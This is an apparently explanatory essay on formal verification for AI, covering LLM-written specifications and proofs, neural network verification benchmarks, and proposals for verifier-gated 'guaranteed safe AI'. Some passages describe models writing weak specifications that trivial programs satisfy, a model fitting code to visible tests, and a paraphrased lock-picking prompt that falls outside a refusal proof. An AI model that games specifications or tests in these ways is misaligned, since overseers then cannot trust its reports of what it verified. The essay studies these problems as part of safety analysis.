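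Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give the model a description of the task in ordinary language along with the formal specification. The share of tasks solved by at least one model went from 87.3% to 86.6% on 157 Dafny tasks, and from 46.8% to 37.8% on the corresponding Verus tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement. However, a task counted as solved if the program met the formal specification, so this measure would miss any benefit from a description that led the model to write the intended program where the specification would have allowed a trivial one.

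### Proofs of the wrong thing

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source to check whether the proofs matched the original tasks. About 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations, so in roughly a quarter of the successes the model had proved something other than what was intended. Both models and people wrote weak specifications. Some people had not fully captured their own descriptions, and the models then gave trivial solutions that correctly met the specifications.

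In practice, someone usually has to write the specification from an informal request. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested how well models do this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. They illustrate the possible errors with a program that searches a sorted list for a number k and returns the first position where it occurs, or −1 if it doesn't occur:

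| Error in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It allows only lists without repeated numbers | The proof doesn't cover valid lists such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| It accepts any position where k occurs | A program that returns a later position can pass |
| It also allows unsorted lists | A correct program may fail, because its method needs a sorted list |
| It doesn't allow the answer −1 | A correct program fails |

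The errors in the top two rows are more dangerous because they can allow a faulty program to have a valid proof. The errors in the bottom two rows mostly waste attempts.

Agarwal and colleagues made the models' specifications executable and ran them on concrete inputs and outputs, including "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51% to 58%, and models with open weights for no more than 26%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Adding more varied tests steadily lowered the measured success, so the true rates may be lower still. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that these tests caught, so an operator who relies on such a judge can approve wrong specifications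 even though the proof checker is sound.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a program's specification together with the proof that the program meets it. They generated 13,716 files for 762 tasks and looked at those that Verus accepted. In one of them, the program was supposed to return the shortest list from a collection, but the specification required only that the result have the right length. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9], which isn't in the collection. If a specification's precondition is impossible to meet, every program satisfies the specification, because there are no inputs on which a program could fail.

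Wang and colleagues checked the accepted files for empty specifications, tested the specifications on concrete cases and compared them with references. Only 42.3% of the files passed all three checks. This figure probably understates the quality of the specifications, because the comparison flags a specification whenever Verus fails to prove it equivalent to the reference, and a failed proof doesn't establish a difference. In 84% of the flagged files, at least one of the failed proofs was of a kind that fails when the new specification guarantees more than the reference, which is harmless if the program provably meets it. The concrete cases are firmer evidence, and 23.6% of the accepted files failed on them. The references were not fully reliable either. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 for closer review and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 generated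 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

### Mathematical results with and without a Lean proof

In mathematics, the statement to prove is often known in advance, so the benefit of a proof checker is easier to see. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

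A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. A proof checker stops errors from spreading this way because it accepts a proof that uses an earlier result only if that result also has a valid proof. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, some to repair proofs. These numbers don't give an error rate, since hardly anyone had had time to read the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof,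 which make up more than half of the collection.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been more cautious in August, when it published ten results, each with a formal proof, over 249 pages. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that in October, too, the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This seems right, because readers could then have concentrated on whether those results were new and important, which Lean can't check.

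The text accompanying a valid Lean proof may still be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument used the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

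Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For one estimate, OpenAI's paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

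This matters less for programs. Mathematicians need the written argument because they want to understand why a theorem is true, while the user of a sorting program needs only the program, and the proof is about that program directly. But the statement being proved matters more for programs. Mathematicians have usually agreed on the statement before anyone proves it, whereas the specification of a new program may have had no readers except its author. Translating the statement can go wrong even in mathematics. Epoch AI had an AI translate 18 open problems into Lean for a benchmark and warned that errors might remain, although the translations had passed an initial review.

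### Who writes the specification

Writing a specification by hand may take more work than writing the program. Imperial College London argues that for a messy real-world application, a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Programmers normally work out many details while they write the code, and a specification forces them to settle those details in advance. If the model writes the specification, programmers avoid this work, but a misunderstanding of the request can enter both the specification and the code, in which case the proof will still succeed.

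As a compromise, the model can draft the specification and a person can approve it. For sorting, she would need to read only two short clauses, however complicated the program. She also wouldn't need to be fluent in logic if she used Agarwal and colleagues' method of running the specification on concrete cases. She can see that an empty list is the wrong output for [3, 1, 3], so if the specification accepts it, she knows it needs another clause. But this is still testing, applied to the specification instead of the program, so it finds only the gaps that the examples reveal.

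Many useful specifications are incomplete, which is the best reply to the objection that complete ones are too hard to write. For example, a proof that a program never reads beyond the end of a list excludes a class of crashes and security holes for every input, even though it doesn't describe what the program is for. Imperial College London gives the example of a programming language in which the type of a matrix includes its dimensions, so the compiler rejects any program that multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes before anyone runs it. Partial specifications like these are short and apply to many programs, so programmers can write them once, check them carefully and reuse them.

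Partial specifications also combine well with tests. The empty-list program satisfies the ordering clause for every input, but a single test with a non-empty list exposes it. Bursuc and colleagues recommend hiding such tests from the model and running them only after the proof has passed, because a model that sees the tests can easily write a program that passes them all. Together, the proof and the tests can give a worst-case guarantee for the clauses in the specification and ordinary test evidence for everything else. The label "verified" doesn't distinguish the proved properties from the tested ones, so the operator has to know which are which.

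## Proving a property of the network itself

Proving that a generated program is correct does not make the model that wrote it more reliable. But a trained network with fixed weights is itself a mathematical formula, built from additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so a verifier can try to prove that it has a given property for every input in a stated set. The best-known example involves networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft.

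### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft computers. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had not failed in any of them, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

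In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead tried to prove properties of a prototype of these networks. Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which it appears, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. The network has six layers between input and output, with 300 neurons in total. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and passes on ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a negative sum becomes zero.

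One property, φ₃, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the conditions on the input are

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

where a ψ of about 3.14 means that the intruder is flying in the opposite direction. Whenever these hold, at least one kind of turn must have a lower score than "clear of conflict":

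min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) < y_clear

The verifier looks for an input that meets the conditions and violates this inequality. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region. Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ for all 42 networks they tested in 7.8 hours, or about 11 minutes per network. The region is small, though. At these speeds the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, and the proof does not cover an intruder 3,000 feet away.

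They tested ten properties. The verifier spent about 110 hours on the one about distant, slow intruders, proving it for 41 networks and running out of time on the other four. For another property, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed this fault, and retraining was meant to fix it. A third property failed on 35 of 36 networks because the specification was wrong. The behaviour it ruled out was acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

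### A proof with two neurons

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, shows how such proofs work. Its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a range and works through the network layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron, so y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but higher than necessary, because the two neurons cannot both output 1 at once. That would require x₁ and x₂ each to exceed the other by 1.

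Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. The input (1, 0) gives y = 1, so no smaller upper bound is possible.

If the specification were y ≤ 1.5, interval arithmetic alone could not prove it, even though it is true. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can badly overestimate the possible outputs but work well in practice.

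### How the number of cases grows

Each neuron is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to bound. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem entirely. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying such networks is NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

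In practice, many combinations are impossible or irrelevant. In the example with two neurons, one split settled the state of both. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons produced bounds that fixed the states of the rest. Their proofs of φ₃ took 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network.

Newer verifiers put off splitting by using better bounds. Instead of a range of numbers, they carry a linear formula in the inputs through the network. Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of ReLU then lies on or below the straight line between its two end points:

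ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so each neuron's output is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the verifier obtains the exact bound without any splitting.

This does not always work. For the output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the same method gives a bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is again 1. The verifier then splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, the line for the second neuron gives at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1, so this case is finished. If it is active, the bound is still 1.5, and the verifier has to split on the second neuron too. The output is then x₁ − x₂ if the second neuron is inactive and 2x₁ − 1 if it is active, both at most 1. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of four. This method is called branch-and-bound. In a large network, a bound found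 early can eliminate an enormous number of cases, although in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Small changes to one input

For most networks it is hard to write a property like φ₃, because nobody can define by inequalities which images show a cat. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every input x′ whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ. This property can be specified with just an image and a value of δ, without defining a cat. Proving it doesn't establish that the label is correct.

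The time a proof takes rises steeply with δ. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues proved robustness for δ = 0.01 in 6 seconds, but needed four hours for δ = 0.1. At another input, they found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved there was none for δ = 0.025. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network side by side, and succeeded only on small networks.

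How well bound propagation works also depends on the shape of the set of permitted inputs. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that bound propagation works very well when each number in the input may change separately, but struggles when the limit is on the total (Euclidean) distance. The permitted inputs then form a ball, and the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is how many numbers the input has. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, that is a factor of about 55.

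### The 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools on the same tasks in a yearly competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of tasks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool solves a task if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample within the time limit, often a minute or two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 94%.

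The table gives the results of the best tool on some of these sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 | 89% |
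| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu task. One of them, PyRAT, proved the property in each of the first 45 tasks in less than three seconds. Some of the progress since 2017 comes from faster hardware.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, and each pixel value could change by at most one brightness step out of 255. The designers had removed the easiest transformer tasks and those for which they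 could find counterexamples, so the percentages are not shares of all images.

The table omits the result of a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks but gave incorrect answers on other sets. The competition exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had removed transformer tasks with known counterexamples, so false proofs would probably go unnoticed here. Vibecheck, which two researchers generated with Claude Code in two months, came second overall with no recorded errors, but this is evidence from testing rather than proof that it is sound. Rounding is another source of doubt, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against it did not guarantee soundness. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that a separate program could check, as Lean does.

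Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that an image classifier trained this way labels 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 would not make the classifier mislabel the image. When the developers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

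Of these networks, the image generators are the most relevant to prompting. Each produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the request for every input in a small range. Cheng and colleagues could only sample this kind of relation between request and result in their experiments on formality, whereas a proof here covers the whole range. However, the proof applies to the second network's estimate, which may differ from the distance shown in the image.

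### Attempts on text

The sentence classifiers in the table are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Their designers used the language model Sentence-BERT to represent each sentence as 30 numbers. They then altered characters and words, had another model write paraphrases, and drew the smallest box containing the numbers for all these variants. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the intended label. It disproved this for 61% of the boxes, although a point with the wrong label may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover a classifier with 4,000 parameters but not Sentence-BERT.

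*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend interpretability findings from a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. Like local robustness, this covers only inputs near a chosen one.

*BlockCert* (2025) instead examines how closely a copy assembled from extracted blocks follows the original transformer. It combines each block's error with a constant L that limits how much the block can magnify differences in its input. If L is at most 1 for every block, the errors add up. If every block could double a difference, an error in the first of 20 blocks could grow by a factor of 2¹⁹, or about 500,000. The paper measures the errors on a set of test prompts, assumes limits on L that it cannot prove for whole models, and explicitly claims no guarantee for all inputs.

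Other work does not try to cover every input. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studies classifiers that screen prompts for a language model, and argues that errors build up so much across a transformer's layers that the usual bounds are too loose to be informative. Its certificates therefore cover a distribution fitted to harmful prompts, as represented by the classifier's internal numbers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of unsafe outputs. Such a bound is useful when failures are rare, but it is not a worst-case guarantee.

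### The same request in other words

Suppose a verifier proved that a model's most probable answer to "How do I pick a lock?" is a refusal, and that this remains so under every small change to the numbers that represent the prompt. A language model represents each token by a fixed list of numbers, and different tokens have different lists. If the permitted changes are too small to turn any token in the prompt into another, the proof covers infinitely many inputs, but the only real prompt among them is the original. The developer could have tested that prompt by running the model.

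"What's the easiest way to open a door without its key?" has different tokens, and more of them, so it lies outside the set. The model could answer it in full and the proof would still be valid. A small change to an image's pixels usually preserves its meaning, so local robustness covers many pictures that a camera might take. Text has no such convenient measure of closeness. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that reverses its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original.

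A larger set can include some real variants. With five synonyms for each of ten words, a sentence has nearly ten million versions, and a box around the synonyms at each position would contain them all. But the box would also contain all the points between them, which makes the bounds looser. It would also leave out versions in another order, of another length or in another language.

### Computation and the missing formula

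A worst-case guarantee for a large language model faces two obstacles, the first of which is computation. The property "the answer never contains this password" is easy to state precisely, and a program can check any single answer instantly. But sampling gives every output some chance of appearing, so the property would have to refer to the most probable tokens or set a limit on the password's probability. Even then, the verifier would have to cover all permitted prompts, in a network many thousands of times larger than the vision transformers in the competition. A 500-token answer also requires 500 runs of the network, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

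Better methods may reduce this obstacle. Researchers have tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network computes its answers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers to simpler abstract machines whose abilities theorists already understand.

Nobody has a formula for a property such as "not deceptive", so even unlimited computing power would not make it possible to prove. The sentence "The backup is complete" may be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another, depending on whether the backup is complete, what information the model had, and what the user will conclude. None of these can be determined from the text alone. A developer could train a classifier to recognise deception and prove that the classifier's score for the model's output always stays low, much as the designers of the image generators used a second network to estimate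 distance. However, any deceptive text that the classifier failed to recognise would still satisfy the specification.

Even for ACAS Xu, the formula is a substitute for what people want, which is for the aircraft not to collide. The formula φ₃ only concerns which of five scores is lowest. Whether the advice prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards, which the network's weights don't determine. Katz and colleagues therefore suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of the positions from which a collision cannot occur.

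## Proving a system safe relative to a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose including a system's surroundings in the proof that it is safe. They argue that an AI system in a safety-critical role should come with a quantitative guarantee about its effects, such as a proved upper limit on the probability that it injures someone. The position paper contains definitions and examples but no experiments.

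### The three parts of a guarantee

The guarantee combines a world model of the system's surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model.

In the formal version, a policy π gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations and actions. For every state of the world and every action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The set contains one distribution if the modellers claim to know the exact probabilities, and more if they leave some open, for example because nobody knows how often a customer will do something foolish. The specification assigns the policy and world model together a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of an injury under any distribution the model allows. The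 verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system passes if the result is within an agreed limit.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The world model lets people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and turn whenever they like, without assigning probabilities to their choices. The specification is that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. At speed v, the robot needs v/2 seconds to stop and travels v²/4 metres in that time, while a person can come up to v metres closer. It can therefore still stop in time if its distance d from the nearest person satisfies

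d ≥ v²/4 + v

which means 3 metres at full speed and 1.25 metres at half speed.

### Using a model that nobody trusts

Suppose a large neural network plans the robot's movements, and nobody can interpret it or prove anything about it. Every tenth of a second, the network proposes a change of speed. A short program then assumes the worst case, that the nearest person walks straight towards the robot until the next proposal. If the inequality would still hold at that point, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise, it brakes.

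The inequality holds at the start, when the robot is at rest. The program accepts only proposals that it has checked will preserve the inequality, and braking preserves it because the right-hand side is exactly the distance that braking needs. So the inequality always holds, by the same reasoning as for the loop invariant of the sorting program. As long as people and brakes behave as described, the robot never drives into anyone, even if the network proposes actions that would cause a collision.

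The proposal's main attraction is that it sets no conditions on how developers build the AI, because the AI's outputs take effect only after the verifier has approved them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a world model to be easier to understand than a capable policy, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Nobody could write down the right inequality for a power grid by hand, but an AI could search for it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann describes certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. In the robot example, the certificate would be the expression d − v²/4 − v, with a proof that it never becomes negative. A neural network could learn a similar expression for the grid, and a small trusted program would check it. A wrong certificate would fail the check, and the operator would lose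 only time.

Dalrymple and colleagues add a runtime monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong. If it finds any, a simpler backup controller has to take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous.

### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
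|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones (2) or fully audited by experts (3) | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or ordinary language interpreted by an AI | Formal rules for limited properties (3), some with learned concepts (4) or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Comprehensive hand-written rules (6), or everything people might want (7) |
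| Verifier (0–10) | Tests, including automated searches for failures (1–5) | Methods that would cover every case if they ran forever (6–7) | A known limit on what remains uncovered (8), a sound bound on the probability of failure (9), or one with a proof that people can read (10) |

Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier of grade 8 or higher for a strong guarantee, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes weaker guarantees that hold only as computation grows without limit. These may not bound the error after any actual run.

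A high grade for one part doesn't make up for a low grade in another. If a grade 9 verifier uses a black-box simulator, its proof applies only to the simulator. But engineers can mix grades within a system, for instance by modelling its sensors exactly and the people around it more crudely.

### How errors in the world model enter the bound

If oil on the warehouse floor halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 6 metres to stop from full speed, but the proof allows for only 3. The proof is still valid for the floor it models, where the robot has full braking power.

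For models with probabilities, a simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the real and the modelled probability of any event differ by at most e. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most r, the real probability is at most

r + e

For example, if r were one in a million and e were 1%, the bound on the real risk would be 1.0001%. A better proof that lowered r to one in a billion would hardly change the bound. The real risk may be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't show that.

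To get a bound of two in a million, the engineers would have to know that the model's error is at most one in a million. By the rule of three, establishing this by observation for a single kind of accident would take about three million trials without one, as many as testing the system directly. A world model saves work only if they can test its parts separately and combine the results. Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, and each passes 3,000 trials without a failure. With 95% confidence for each, their failure rates are at most one in a thousand. If they fail independently, both fail together at most once in a million trials, so 6,000 trials support a bound that would take about three million to establish directly. But independence is an assumption of the world model. If fog blinds both sensors at once, they may fail together once in a thousand trials.

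Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. A system that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in a million and one step per second, this gives 92% for a day but only 7.5% for 30 days. An error in the model need not cause harm, so the real figure may be much higher. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This shortens the period each proof must cover, but the engineers still need evidence that the model remains accurate.

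### Writing down what harm is

The robot's specification was easy to write because speed and contact are physical quantities. Specifying that an assistant never gives harmful advice is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition of harm that uses a causal model, a set of equations for calculating what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default utility, the level normally expected. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

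Suppose an assistant recommends a drug that leaves a patient with a utility of 0.6, when another drug would have left her with 0.9. The recommendation harmed her if the default is 0.8, but not if the default is 0.5, even though she would have been much better off with the other drug. Somebody therefore has to choose the default and the utilities, and the world model has to predict how she would have responded to a drug she never took. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point.

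They also discuss replacing harm with something easier to measure, but this is risky when a capable system optimises for the substitute. For instance, if a hospital's assistant had to keep readmissions low, it could discourage sick patients from coming back. Another option is to require that the assistant never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require reading the assistant's beliefs reliably, which is difficult when nobody understands how the model works.

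Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits. One argument is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. That alone is weak evidence against the proposal, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and engineers have still verified useful ones. Choosing the default utility would remain difficult even with unlimited computing power.

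Partial specifications avoid much of this. A machine that makes DNA to order could refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens. A programmer could specify this check as a text comparison, though it would miss new pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues regard such machines as an achievable early goal. They also describe a more ambitious one, an AI that verifies for any sequence that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. This would require a model of how molecules cause disease.

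### Whether the world is too complicated to model

Critics of the proposal doubt that such a model is possible in the near future. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. The model would also need data about the people exposed. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics could not be used to determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

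One reply is that a model can support a guarantee without being an accurate simulation, as long as it leaves out nothing dangerous. The robot's world model includes every path that a person can take at up to 2 metres per second, without predicting which one they will take. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour as a set of possibilities like this, all of which the verifier must check. This makes the system more cautious. If the model allowed people to run at 5 metres per second, the robot would need 6 metres of clear floor at full speed and might hardly move in a busy warehouse. The method seems much less promising for viruses, because if the model included every conceivable effect of an unfamiliar sequence, the verifier would reject nearly all new research.

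Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument has a gap, because an attacker, human or artificial, only needs to predict the consequences of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way harm could happen. The AI's own world model might also be unreadable, so nobody could audit it.

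Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. They are right, and this is an advantage over tests whose conditions nobody has written down. A regulator can dispute a written assumption that warehouse workers never run, for example. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the resulting bound may be too weak to be useful.

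Matching a proof to a physical object is also a problem. A laboratory may receive a DNA synthesiser with a valid proof and have no practical way to confirm that its circuits are the ones described in the proof. Checking a chatbot on a distant server is harder still, because the user sees only its answers. Ammann treats this as an open problem. Dalrymple and colleagues refer to proposals for hardware that reveals tampering, since attackers have already broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

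### Proof as one layer of protection

A more modest position is that proofs are worth having for software, even if no proof will ever cover an AI's effects on society. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world, and it doesn't stop attacks through channels the specification omits, such as the time a computation takes. People who hold this view want to verify the code that other protections depend on, including programs for remote login and the barriers that confine an AI to part of a computer. The AI could also be required to prove that a piece of code meets a human-written specification before running it.

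Spacecraft engineers already use proofs in this limited way. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to look for design errors in its landing computer. They did not try to prove that the landing would succeed, which also depended on the atmosphere, the parachute and the ground.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how much proofs can cover. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and favours a mixture of methods, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. At the other extreme, the talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling medicines. Dalrymple and colleagues are more moderate than the name of their approach suggests. They also recommend a portfolio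 of methods, and expect narrow successes such as verified sensors to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) include such guarantees among many other methods in *Singapore Consensus*, a summary of research priorities they discussed with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including Dalrymple. They divide the development of trustworthy systems into specification, design and verification, with risk assessment beforehand and monitoring afterwards. They define verification to include qualitative justifications as well as quantitative guarantees, so a proof is only one way to verify a system. They treat checking whether the specification itself meets people's needs as a separate task, called validation.

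### World models that a system learns

If experts can't write a sufficiently good world model, a system might learn one from experience and estimate its errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research agenda for this. The system would learn a simplified model of its surroundings and a bound on how far the model's predictions can differ from reality. This bound would serve as e in the calculation above. Existing estimates of this error are conservative, and they often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the system has explored all of its surroundings.

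That assumption fails when the system improves. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned mainly from one corridor and then discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because no forklift passed during the few visits. A system that looks for faster routes will favor such places, so its plans may depend on the model where the model is least reliable. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

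One method keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. It has worked for small problems with a lot of data, but Delgrange points out that no practical algorithms yet use it to plan with learned models in more general settings.

A language model could also write a new world model when the surroundings change. If someone blocks a corridor, the language model would describe the new layout in a formal modelling language, and a verifier would check the description against the specification and return any counterexamples. This check can find contradictions and unsafe plans, but it can't detect that the description omits a second blocked corridor, which the robot has to discover by observation.

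### What the Safeguarded AI programme has built

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to Ammann, the plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, nine teams were starting work on methods for quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

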